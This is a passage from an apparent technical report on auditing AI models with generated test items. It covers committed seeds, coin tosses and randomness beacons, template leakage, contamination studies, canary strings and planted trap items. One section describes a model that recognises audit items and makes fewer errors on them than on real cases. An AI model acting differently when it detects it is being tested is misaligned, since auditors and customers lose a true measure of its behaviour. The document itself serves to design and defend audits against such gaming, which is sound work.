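
The auditor adds a step before commit-sample-prove and another after it:

1. The auditor picks s at random and publishes a commitment to G and s.
2. The owner commits to its model.
3. The auditor derives the items from s and sends them to the owner.
4. The owner proves its score on them.
5. The auditor opens its commitment by publishing G, s and the random string it used to commit. Anyone can now run G and check that it produces the same items.

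The hiding property keeps the items from the owner until step 3, and the binding property stops the auditor from replacing the seed once it knows which model it is testing. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Ed Felten's version for airport security checks. The agency commits to a secret random value each morning, and at the end of the day the public can verify that it chose travellers at random and not by their looks.

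In any one audit, the seed has to stay secret until the owner has committed to its model. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated puzzle stories, argues that nothing needs to stay secret when items come from seeds, because no fixed set exists. That is true of items nobody has generated yet, but not of the seed for a current audit.

The seed must also be long. If it had only 32 bits, the owner could take the first item it received, try up to 4.3 billion seeds until one produced that item, and then derive the rest. This wouldn't affect the test of the committed model, but it would compromise later tests that used the same seed. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) calls for at least 256 bits in its scheme for document-search services that several customers share. The service in that scheme commits to the seed for the random noise in its answers before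 the audit period begins, so it can't choose convenient noise afterwards.

### An auditor that tries many seeds

Opening the seed proves that the items came from it, but not that the auditor chose it at random. Suppose a model errs on 7% of all generated claims, and the auditor passes models that err on at most 5% of 1,000 items. About one seed in 170 would produce a set that this model would pass. An auditor that wanted to help the owner could try seeds until it found one that the model passed, and only then publish its commitment. An auditor working for a rival could look for an unusually hard set.

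A joint coin toss stops either side from choosing the seed alone:

1. The auditor picks a random string s_A and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The owner commits to its model and sends its own random string, s_O, in the clear.
3. The auditor combines the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

If either string is random and independent of the other, the seed is random too. Neither party can choose its string to suit the other's, because the auditor commits to s_A before seeing s_O and the owner chooses s_O before seeing s_A. The auditor can still keep the items from the owner until it is ready to send them.

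The coin toss protects the owner and the auditor from each other, but it doesn't protect customers if the two collude, because the auditor can tell the owner s_A in advance. To protect against collusion, the seed has to depend on something neither of them controls.

One option is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, which a group of independent organisations runs jointly. Drand publishes a value every three seconds, and nobody can predict or change a value unless enough of those organisations collude.

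Their system, NoCherry, is designed to let a party that holds private data, such as an unpublished test set, show outsiders a fair sample of it. The holder registers a commitment to every item with several independent servers, and the beacon value two rounds later determines which items it must reveal. A server rejects any commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due. It must not move a late commitment to another round, because then different servers might select different samples. The sample is unbiased if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers reports the time honestly.

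An auditor without a generator could use the same method to choose a test set from a pool of collected items. Committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds on a laptop.

### A party that stops midway

In the joint coin toss, the auditor learns the seed first. If it dislikes the items, it can claim to have lost the random string that opens its commitment and ask to start again. With ten such draws, the 0.6% chance of a favourable set for the 7% model grows to nearly 6%. The auditor could prevent this by giving that string to several independent trustees before the toss, so that they can finish the audit without the auditor. Otherwise, the rules have to define in advance who is at fault if the string is missing, and an auditor's failure to open its commitment shouldn't count against the owner.

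A public beacon alone doesn't stop the data holder from discarding draws it dislikes. In NoCherry, the holder can work out which items it must reveal as soon as the beacon value appears. If any are embarrassing, it can abandon the draw, blame a server that didn't respond, and register again. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect when the holder must reveal 100 of 1,000 items. If ten of the 1,000 are embarrassing, the holder avoids revealing any of them 35% of the time with one draw, but 88% of the time if it can make five draws and show only the best. With fifty embarrassing items, five draws raise its chance from 0.45% to 2.2%.

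They repair this by fixing a name for the draw in advance. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name. After the draw, whoever relies on the result queries every required server for what it registered under that name, instead of taking the holder's word. If any server has a commitment, the holder must complete that draw or fail. The holder may start again under a new name only if all the required servers answer and none has a commitment under the old name. This rule is strict, since a real fault at one server can also make an honest holder fail. The repair also works only if holders can't invent new identities, because a holder that chooses its own names and keys can still make many draws.

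In another design, everyone publishes a random contribution in the clear, so there is no later opening for anyone to withhold. A deliberately slow computation then turns the contributions into the final value. As a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* explains, the delay prevents the last contributor from working out the result in time to adjust its contribution.

### Later cycles and unused items

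If an auditor uses one seed for several audit cycles and reveals it after the first, the model's owner can generate the items for later cycles and train on them. For example, if the first cycle uses items 1 to 10,000 and the second uses items 10,001 to 20,000, the owner can generate the second set before it is used. Keeping the seed secret until the last cycle would prevent this, but then nobody could check the earlier audits for years.

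Each cycle therefore needs its own seed. The auditor can derive them all from one master key k, with s_t = F(k, t) for cycle t, and commit to each separately at the start. Opening the third seed then reveals nothing about the fourth, because F's outputs look random to anyone without k. Publishing all the commitments at once also stops the auditor from choosing later seeds in response to earlier results. The auditor can still search for favourable seeds before the first cycle, so each seed should also depend on a coin toss or a public value.

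A similar problem can arise within a cycle. Suppose the auditor generates 20,000 items from one seed, uses 10,000, and keeps the rest for a second owner. Opening the seed exposes the unused items too. The simplest fix is to give each batch its own seed and commitment, and open only the seeds of batches already used.

The auditor can also prove, one item at a time, that items came from the seed. *A practical and provable technique to make randomized systems accountable* describes a generator that produces, with each random value, a proof that it came from a given seed, while keeping future values unpredictable. If the auditor used such a generator in place of F, it could justify every item it had sent without revealing the seed.

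Outsiders may also want to check the quality of the unused items. The auditor can use a public value to choose a random tenth of them to reveal. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that this would expose at least one bad item more than 99% of the time if there were fifty, but only 10% of the time if there were one.

### A secret seed or a future public value

Couteau and colleagues propose doing without a secret seed. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the scoring rules and the way of turning a public value into random bits. A later event, such as a named lottery draw, then determines the items. The public value reveals the items to everyone at once, while a secret seed lets the auditor control who learns them and when:

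| | Secret seed from a joint coin toss | Future public value |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can derive the items | When the owner's string arrives | When the value appears |
| The owner learns the items | When the auditor sends them | When the value appears |
| Rivals and the public can derive them | When the auditor opens the seed | When the value appears |
| Who could choose a favourable set | The owner and the auditor together | Anyone who can steer the source |

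Before the draw, a public value is safer than a secret seed because nobody has anything to steal or sell. After the draw, the items are useless for testing any model whose owner had not yet committed, so a model committed later needs a new value. With a secret seed, the auditor can test a later model on the same items if the owners of the models already tested have not shared them.

An auditor can also combine a secret string s_A with a public value v. The auditor commits to s_A and the owner commits to its model before v appears, and the seed is then F(s_A, v). Even if the two collude, they can't search for a favourable set of items, because neither knows v when they commit. Rivals can't derive the items until the auditor opens s_A. The scheme still needs a register to stop the owner and auditor from preparing many commitments and showing only the best, and the auditor can still refuse to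 open s_A.

Couteau and colleagues like lotteries because anyone able to rig one could profit more from doing something other than passing an audit. But a single draw may not be random enough. A lottery that picks 6 numbers from 49 has about 14 million outcomes, so an owner could generate every possible test set in advance and look for a bad model that passes as many of them as possible. Combining six draws gives about 2^142 outcomes, far too many to list.

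### What the auditor saves with a generator

Couteau and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting items. In black-box sampling, each request returns a random item from the population and the auditor can't control which one, as when collecting real claims. In gray-box sampling, the auditor chooses the random bits and runs G on them to get an item. The owner can get the same item by running G on the same bits.

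Suppose a model errs on 9% of 10,000 generated claims, but the owner says it errs on only 5%. The audit could go like this:

1. The auditor sends a short seed that determines all 10,000 claims, without generating any of them.
2. The owner generates the claims, runs the model, and reports which ones the model got wrong. To turn 900 errors into 500, it has to lie about at least 400 claims.
3. The auditor picks claims at random, generates only those, and checks the model's answers.

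Each check has at least a 4% chance of finding a lie, so the chance that all 170 checks miss is at most about 0.1%. The auditor generates and scores 170 claims, while the owner handles all 10,000.

In general, the costs depend on g, the gap between a tolerable deviation and one the auditor should catch:

| | Real population | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Items the auditor collects or generates | order 1/g² | order 1/g |
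| Items the auditor scores | order 1/g | order 1/g |
| Items the owner scores | order 1/g² | order 1/g² |
| What the auditor sends to define the test set | Every item | A short seed |

If g is 1 percentage point, and ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs 10,000 real items but only 100 generated ones. It has to score the same number of items either way.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid the larger number of samples for a real population. A cheating owner can behave exactly as an honest owner would if the population were slightly different. The auditor then can't use the owner's messages to tell the two cases apart and has to rely on its own samples. It needs on the order of 1/g² of them to distinguish two error rates that differ by about g. A generator avoids this because both sides know which random bits define the test set, so the owner can't pretend that the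 claims came from a different population.

The saving depends on several conditions:

- **The model and the generator must be final.** The owner has to fix both before it learns the auditor's random choices. It must also report its results before it learns which items the auditor will check, and the public value that selects the test set can't supply those later choices.
- **Both sides must score alike.** If their scores can differ arbitrarily on 1% of items, because of ambiguous cases for example, g has to exceed 2 points. With g at 5 points, this much disagreement requires about 2.8 times as much scoring from both sides.
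- **The claimed rate must be well away from 0% and 100%.** If the owner claims that its model never errs, about 300 real items are enough to catch a true error rate above 1% with 95% probability. The price is that one mistake fails the model.
- **The auditor must be able to get the model's answers.** Couteau and colleagues assume that it can query the model directly.

In a confidential audit, the auditor could instead ask for a proof of inference on each item it checks. The owner would then prove 170 answers instead of 10,000, but the auditor would see those answers as well as the final score. Couteau and colleagues have not worked out this combination, and they leave the connection between their protocols and cryptographic commitments to future work.

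The saving also matters little if G is a quick script that can produce a million claims in a minute, but it does matter when each item needs a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

### Generated items and real cases

A certificate based on generated items describes the generator's population, D_G. To draw conclusions about real cases, the auditor must know how far D_G is from the real population. Couteau and colleagues measure this by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. If the distance is at most τ, any error rate or approval rate differs by at most τ between them. With τ = 0.01, a model that errs on 5% of generated claims errs on 4% to 6% of real ones.

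Rates within a group are much less secure. If the group makes up a share β of the generated items, Couteau and colleagues show that a rate within it can shift by at most

2τ/(β − τ).

With τ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. If a certificate then states that the model wrongly denies 5% of claims from this group, the real rate could be as high as 55%.

This formula gives a safe upper limit, but the true worst case is smaller. Of 10,000 generated claims, 500 come from the group, and a distance of 0.01 allows 100 claims to change. If all 100 are in the group and switch from right decisions to wrong ones, the group's error rate rises by 100/500, or 20 points. No other change of that size raises the error rate more, so the exact limit is τ/β = 0.2. An auditor with a 5% limit would still learn very little about this group, even though the two populations are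 99% alike. The auditor could generate items for each group separately, but would then need to know how well the generator imitates each one.

Couteau and colleagues warn that measuring τ may take many real samples, and their protocols don't measure it. Showing that τ is large is easier. If a simple program labels 90% of generated claims as generated but only 10% of real ones, τ must be at least 0.8. Claims written from templates would probably be this easy to spot, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about real claims. The model might still do equally well on both, but the auditor would need other evidence to show it.

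A dishonest owner can exploit the difference between generated and real items. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, models a system that recognises a share d of audit items and cuts its failure rate on those by a fraction ε. If its true failure rate is p, the audit measures p(1 − dε). For example, if an insurer's model errs on 40% of real claims, recognises 95% of generated ones and makes 90% fewer errors on those it recognises, the audit would measure an error rate of only 5.8%. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because a single set of weights can contain both behaviours.

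*Conformance as a Distribution* addresses this by using the auditor's secret randomness to choose among real cases. The auditor commits to a random selection of future cases before the first one arrives, judges the selected cases afterwards, and reveals the selection with its report. The selection is secret until then, so the system can't treat those cases differently. With a committed seed, the auditor could select claim number i whenever F(s, i) falls in the lowest 1% of its range, which would give about 500 items from 50,000 claims a month. These items come from the population the model serves, so the auditor doesn't need to know τ, but it again has to wait for claims to arrive and find out the right decision on each.

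## Can an owner learn the generator from items it has seen?

An owner can use the items from earlier audits to learn what kinds of item a generator produces, and can then train its next model on those kinds. An unpredictable seed doesn't prevent this, because it hides only which item comes next. Many generators work from a fixed list of templates, each with its own wording and solution procedure and with blanks for names and numbers. Such a generator can keep producing new items, but each is a variation on a template. For example, TemplateGSM, a collection of school mathematics problems, has about 7.47 million problems but only 7,473 templates, or roughly 1,000 problems per template, according to *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026).

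The seed protocol makes the owner's task even easier because the auditor publishes the generator at the end. The owner can then run it with its own seeds to produce unlimited practice material. To prevent this, the auditor could commit to each template separately and open only the ones it has used.

### How quickly the templates run out

As an illustration, suppose a generator has 500 equally likely templates. Each item misses a given template with probability 499/500, so after n items the expected share of templates that the owner has not seen is (1 − 1/500)^n:

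| Items revealed | Share of templates unseen | Expected number unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.9% | 409 |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 68 |
| 2,000 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | practically none |

If the owner's next model gets every item from a seen template right and every other item wrong, it will score 86.5% on average after 1,000 revealed items and 95% after about 1,500. An accuracy audit with 10,000 items therefore reveals practically the whole generator in one cycle. The auditor would need about 95,000 templates to leave 90% of them unseen after such an audit.

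Real templates are rarely equally likely to appear. An owner usually takes longer to see the rare ones, but they also affect the next score less. The illustration also assumes that a model masters a template as soon as its owner has seen one example. Later evidence shows that this is too pessimistic for at least some models.

### Learning the task or learning the generator

Training on generated items is sometimes legitimate. If the insurer's model learns from them that the policy excludes dental work after a missed check-up, it has learned something the audit is meant to test, and it will decide real claims better. But if hospital names happen to appear only in generated claims that deserve approval, the model could learn to approve any claim that names a hospital. It would then score well on new generated claims and badly on real ones.

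*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the objection that developers may just want to train on all common tasks, in which case narrow learning is good enough. An insurer could make the same argument only if the generator covered every kind of claim its customers file.

The auditor can separate the two kinds of learning by comparing three scores. It picks some templates at random and keeps them out of the first audit. In the next cycle, after the owner has committed to its new model, the auditor sends new items from templates the owner has seen, items from the held-out templates, and real claims. The owner proves a score on each group. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

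| Seen templates | Held-out templates | Real claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95% | 95% | The model learned the task |
| 96% | 70% | 70% | The model learned particular templates |
| 96% | 95% | 70% | The model learned habits that all the templates share, or real claims are harder |
| 96% | 70% | 95% | The held-out templates are faulty or unusually hard |

As with refreshed benchmarks, a model whose owner has seen none of the items can help to separate difficulty from exposure.

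The precision of a model's score on held-out templates depends more on the number of templates than on the number of items. Suppose the auditor generates 1,000 items from 50 held-out templates, and the model answers either all or none of each template's items correctly. If it succeeds on 80% of the templates, the standard error of its score is about 5.7 percentage points, the same as for 50 independent items.

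*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar three-level design, testing on 13 categories of generated task used in training, 10 withheld categories from the same collection, and outside benchmarks. *AgentLTL* (2026) sorts its 12 test templates by how closely they resemble the training templates. Four have a simplified version in training, seven share some structure with the training templates, and one shares nothing with them.

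An auditor without spare templates can alter the items instead, for example by renaming people, changing numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues recommend finalizing these changes before scoring, then reporting the original and altered scores with their margins of error. They treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model depends on the template.

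### Renamed and renumbered problems

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the variants, and the researchers suggested that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

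Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for dependence among the 50 variants of a problem. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after correcting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which they had no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

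This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, the test could miss a real drop of a few points. The 20 models were also all older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Newer models have shown drops too. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), every model tested did worse on the GSM-Symbolic variants. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turned competition problems into templates and measured whether models answered the variants consistently. DeepSeek-R1 and SEED-THINK, two of the strongest models in the study, lost less than 5% on one set of problems, but frontier models lost up to 28.1% of their scores on harder problems. A consistency measure penalises occasional slips as well as memorisation, so these drops do not measure contamination alone.

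The main lesson of GSM-Symbolic for an auditor designing test items is that changing the numbers in a claim may also make the arithmetic harder. The auditor has to rule that out before blaming the owner.

### How far training on generated tasks transfers

Experiments that train a model on generated items are closer to what an owner would do. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), one model learned to answer questions about the relative positions of objects without seeing 46 of the generator's 196 sentence templates. On 140 benchmark items with at least one missing template, it scored 82%, compared with 31% for the baseline and 95% for a version that had seen every template. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new wording, though the items could also include sentences from templates the model had seen.

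New combinations were much harder. In another task, the model had to say where an object lay relative to a person facing a given direction, and the training data left out certain pairings of direction and answer. On 32 items with the missing pairings, the model scored 33%, not significantly above the baseline's 24%. A version trained on every pairing scored 100%. When the object lay to the south, the model almost always answered "behind", which is right only for someone facing north.

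*MatheMagic* (2025) used mathematics problems with altered rules to test whether training on some rules helps a model with new ones. Training raised accuracy by up to 60.6% on rules the model had practised. When the model trained on eight rules and was tested on a ninth, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 25.5% to a gain of 0.4%.

The fullest comparison between generated and original tasks comes from Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They used ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Nishat and colleagues trained three small models on items from generators that imitate these puzzles:

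| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from generators used in training | 54.4% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
| Original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles, best result | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on small grids | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large grids | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on large grids | 65% | 42.4% | 33.9% |

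An auditor who relied on new items from familiar generators would have thought Qwen3-1.7B could solve over half of the puzzles. But the fall from 54.4% to 3.5% doesn't isolate what the model learned about the generators, because the original puzzles are also harder and Nishat and colleagues report no score on held-out generators.

The grid-size results are easier to interpret because the rules stay the same. Qwen3-1.7B scored 65% on large grids after training on large grids, so they are not simply too hard for it. After training on small grids, it scored 41 points lower on large ones.

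When Nishat and colleagues increased the number of training generators from 60 to 193, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a fixed group of 50 familiar generators rose from 39.3% to 51.6%. Some of what it learned from the additional generators seems to have carried over. Yet the model did well on only about 50 of 191 generators it had trained on and scored near zero on many others, so small models, at least, can train on a generator without mastering it.

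Mastering a generator may not teach a model much else. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reports results for a 360-million-parameter model trained separately on each of 95 generated tasks. The largest gains elsewhere were associated with tasks on which the model ended with middling scores, and fully mastered tasks were not associated with larger gains. A model may master a task only because the task has few possible answers. These results are correlations, so they don't show that mastery itself limits transfer.

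Exposure can also raise scores on unseen items without any generator. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on half of the 250 puzzles they used from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, almost as high as the 87.9% on the half it trained on. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions of the first half worked about equally well. The model's score on a separate benchmark of detective puzzles didn't improve.

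Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, but the evidence that it is shallow is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles before training, barely above the 24% it would get by guessing, so a real improvement might not have shown up there. The training data also included worked solutions from a stronger model, and a better teacher produced larger gains, which suggests that Olmo 3 learned a method as well as answers. Training on rewritten items from MBPP, a programming benchmark, also raised the score on a related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

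Whatever Olmo 3 learned, the result matters for repeated audits. Its score rose by 21 points on the second half of MuSR, which would count as fresh by the usual test because the model hadn't trained on it during the experiment. With a smaller dose, in which rewritten MuSR items made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, three models each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after clean fine-tuning.

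### Frontier models and familiar puzzles

Larger models may have learned a puzzle format before an audit starts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), by the benchmark's organisers, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt presented grids as lists of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in its training. They think a model can overfit even to a private test set if the public puzzles are similar enough, but they cannot say how much this raised scores or whether any developer did it deliberately.

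In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) examined how well five leading models understood puzzles they could solve. The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles. The team then asked them to write the rule as a program, recognise valid examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output. The models passed all five checks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

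At least one of the five models had reportedly trained on the public puzzles, so familiarity may explain part of the difference in scores between the old and new puzzles. But Beger and colleagues also judge the new puzzles to be harder. Requiring a model to pass all five checks lowers scores too, since a model that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

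*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether models do worse when the generator changes. Models fine-tuned for ARC solved 30% to 33% of public ARC-AGI-2 test inputs but only 3 to 5 of 30 puzzles from a new generator, whose puzzles were almost twice as long. A smaller model from NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC contest, did no worse on the new puzzles. With extra training on each puzzle's examples, it solved 6 of the 30 new puzzles and 3 of 18 public inputs. The samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

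### Changing what the owner can practise

The auditor can combine templates so that knowing each one isn't enough. A list of 500 templates gives 124,750 pairs, and 10,000 revealed items would leave about 92% of those pairs unseen. The test can remain largely transparent, because the auditor can publish every template without revealing the combinations. The failures on new pairings of direction and answer suggest that such items would detect some superficial learning. But the auditor must still work out the right answers, and a claim for two treatments may fall under a rule that applies to neither alone. Combined items are also harder, so a model could fail them and still handle ordinary claims well.

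Human-written items help check whether a model relies on patterns that all the templates share. They need a separate score because a small share of them barely affects the total. If people write 10% of the items, a model that gets 60% of those and all the generated items right still scores 96% overall. A reader can judge a human-written claim without understanding the generator's code, but a seed can't show that the claim's writer wasn't trying to favour or fail a particular owner. Drawing the items at random from a committed pool prevents anyone from selecting them after the fact, but the items may still be biased.

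Keeping some templates in reserve protects more directly against practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of interactive games that does this. Its private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which don't show all the private games' mechanics. An auditor with 500 templates could use 100 new ones in each of five cycles, but each cycle would then give a less certain estimate of the model's score across all 500. If the model gets all or none of the items from each template right, 100 randomly chosen templates give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points around a score of 95%, however many items the auditor generates from them.

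Keeping templates in reserve makes the audit harder for the insurer to contest. A commitment shows that the auditor wrote a template in advance, but not that the template's answer key follows the insurer's policy. If the auditor opens templates only after use, the insurer can't challenge an error in the key until it has counted against the insurer's model. The auditor could have an independent reviewer check the reserve beforehand, but that would add one more person who could leak it.

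If the auditor replaces the generator each cycle, it can publish each old version in full. The owner can practise on the old version as much as it likes, but the next audit will use different templates. The change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 gives some idea of how replacement affects scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most of the frontier models it compared lost 40% to 63% of their scores, while systems built for the ARC contest lost 70% to 77%. The contest systems' larger losses are consistent with specialisation in the old puzzles, but the average number of steps in a puzzle also rose from 1.3 to 2.7, and the survey attributes the losses to weak reasoning about combined rules, not to overfitting.

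A new format may protect an audit for only a short time. After ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for every frontier model tested. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. The rise could come from practice on the format, better general ability or both.

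New versions also introduce new mistakes. Beger and colleagues describe two generators for the same ARC puzzle. One keeps the original three-by-three grids, while the other allows wider grids and extends the rule in a way the original examples give little reason to expect. An insurer could fairly object to a similar change in its audit. Checking for such faults takes time. In the project by Islam and colleagues, experts spent an average of 24 minutes on each generated question. At that rate, checking one item from each of 500 new templates would take 200 hours.

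Limiting how many items each owner sees works only if the audit can be done without showing more. With 500 templates, showing an owner 100 items would leave 82% of the templates unseen, but an audit with a 2-point margin of error can require thousands of items. Owners could also pool what they have seen. The auditor could withhold most of the items it scored, but that would require something like secure hardware and leave the owner little evidence to dispute a bad result.

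## Can planted trap items and canary strings reveal training on exposed items?

Planted marks can reveal training if the model's owner trains on the exposed items largely unchanged. An auditor that can't hide its items can mark them so that a model trained on them behaves in a way that other models almost never would. The simplest mark, a canary string, mainly helps developers who want to keep test data out of training. Trap items give better evidence because the auditor can calculate how often an innocent owner would be wrongly implicated. An owner that finds and removes either kind of mark can escape detection.

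### Canary strings

Canary strings became common with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Its tasks, and any discussion of them, were meant to include the same long hexadecimal string so that developers could find and remove them from training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a blog post on their history, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that a filter for the original would catch them too.

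A model can't guess a long random canary string, so a model that produces one has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats an account from the outlet Latent Space that GPT-4's published results left out BIG-bench because the model had memorised the benchmark's canary string.

Two leading models from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, can also reproduce the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone can't establish this because, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out, it can also appear in other posts, so a model could have learned it without seeing any test questions.

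Google filters its training data by searching for the benchmark questions themselves rather than for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that searching for questions is weaker, because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude and discussions that give away an answer. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches questions that people quote without the string, though he would use both methods.

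Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it does filter by canary string, dropping documents that contain the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. It also dropped documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test or shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. Reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still passed these filters. In one case the model's working ended in 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. The system card doesn't explain how a model trained with the canary filter learned the BIG-bench string.

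An auditor could put a different string in each set of items to trace leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches a token to every item in its private portion and searches models' outputs for exact and near matches. But the same token appears in its public repository, so a match points to a leak of the private items only if the developer never had access to the repository, which is hard to establish. Only the last six characters of the token look random, and the rest is the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A match on a longer string that appears nowhere else would be better evidence.

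A cheating owner can delete the canary string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that canaries don't work against a developer who wants to train on the test. Even when the owner is honest, failing to extract a string from the model proves little. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted made-up secrets in fine-tuning data and tried to recover them from the finished models. Recovery depended heavily on how the training masked the surrounding text, so a secret that seems unrecoverable under one training procedure may be recoverable under another.

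### Traps with random answers

Trap items are meant to reveal training through the model's answers. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a phrase such as "Trust your intuition—select one!" to multiple-choice questions and marked an arbitrary option as correct. They put traps like this into a tenth of a test set and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the set once. The model then gave the planted answer to 97.5% of the trap questions, up from 9.2% before fine-tuning.

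A single trap is weak evidence, because some models favour one option when they are unsure. If the planted answer is one of ten options, an innocent model has a 10% chance of favouring the same one. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several traps, each with its own phrase:

1. The tester chooses B phrases and adds each to several questions.
2. For each phrase, it draws a target at random from the K possible answers and marks that answer as correct on all the questions with that phrase.
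3. Later, it gives a model the same questions and finds the model's most frequent answer for each phrase.
4. It counts the phrases for which this answer is the target.

A model that never saw the traps has some favourite answer for each phrase, and the tester drew the target without regard to it. The two therefore agree with probability 1/K, whatever the model's habits. Since the draws are independent, the number of matches M follows a binomial distribution:

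P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(B, j) · (1/K)^j · (1 − 1/K)^(B−j), summed over j from m to B,

where C(B, j) is the number of ways to choose which j traps match.

With ten traps and ten possible targets, exactly five matches have probability 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.149%. Adding the chances of six to ten matches brings the total to about 0.16%:

| Matches out of 10 | Chance for a model that never saw the traps |
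|---|---|
| 1 or more | 65% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% |
| 6 or more | 0.015% |

An auditor that tests many owners needs a stricter limit. If it tests 100 innocent owners and accuses anyone with five or more matches, it has up to a 16% chance of accusing at least one of them. Raising the limit to six lowers this chance to about 1.5%.

The insurer's model is a harder case because it only approves or denies, so K is 2. All ten traps would have to match to bring the chance down to 0.1%. The auditor could use more traps, or ask the model to give one of ten reason codes with each decision.

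### How well the traps worked

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model once on three datasets in which a tenth of the items were traps. Two of the datasets, MMLU-Pro (ten possible targets) and Big-Bench-Hard (seven), have multiple-choice questions. The third, Alpaca, has open-ended instructions, so its targets were mostly opening phrases such as "I love questions like this!"

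With eight traps, the results were as follows:

| Training data | Matches, trained models | Matches, untrained models | Chance of the lowest trained result without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca | 4 to 8 | 0 | 0.50% |
| MMLU-Pro mixed with Big-Bench-Hard | 5 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.043% |

(The paper reports 5.02% for the Alpaca result, but its formula gives 0.50%.) In each row, a threshold set at the lowest result from a trained model would have flagged all five trained models and none of the untrained ones.

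More traps don't always help, because the model has fewer examples of each to learn from. On Alpaca, the lowest result was four matches, both with six traps and with eight. Four matches out of six is stronger evidence, with a false positive rate of 0.127%. Smaller test sets generally did better with fewer traps.

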